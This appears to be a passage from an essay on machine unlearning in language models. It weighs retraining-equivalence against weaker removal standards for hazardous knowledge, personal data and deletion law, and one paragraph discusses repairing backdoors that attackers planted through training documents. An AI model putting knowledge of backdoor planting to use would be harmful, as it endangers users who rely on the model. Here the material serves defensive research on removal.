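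Shankar and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view. They require equivalence to a retrained model for hazardous knowledge, but for memorised personal information they accept a weaker standard, that the knowledge has faded from the model's internal representations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they are asking how thoroughly the developer must remove something, given what an attacker can do, whereas the case for indistinguishability in privacy is mostly about what the removal reveals. A virus recipe should be out of reach even for someone with the weights, but it does no harm if everyone knows that the developer removed it. A man's criminal conviction needs protection from an employer who can only type questions, and it does matter if the employer notices that it was removed.

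Even for personal data, people don't always need indistinguishability. Bogen and colleagues point out that if someone's complaint is that a company used her data without consent, taking it out of the training set may settle the matter, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. They also cite a 2019 ruling by the European Union's top court that required Google to suppress certain search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Barez and colleagues add that deletion laws treat data as either deleted or not, while unlearning methods can offer only degrees of removal.

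*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that the forget loss should depend on what the developer wants to remove, because models seem to produce toxic language and store dangerous facts through different mechanisms. The choice of reference model can also depend on the target. A backdoor comes from particular documents that an attacker planted, so a model retrained without them is the right standard, and the developer has no reason to hide the repair.

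Indistinguishability makes the most sense as a safety goal for a single unpublished document, such as a dangerous virus's genetic sequence that a laboratory released by mistake. The developer can identify the document exactly, few people know that it matters, and a refusal by the model would confirm that it does.
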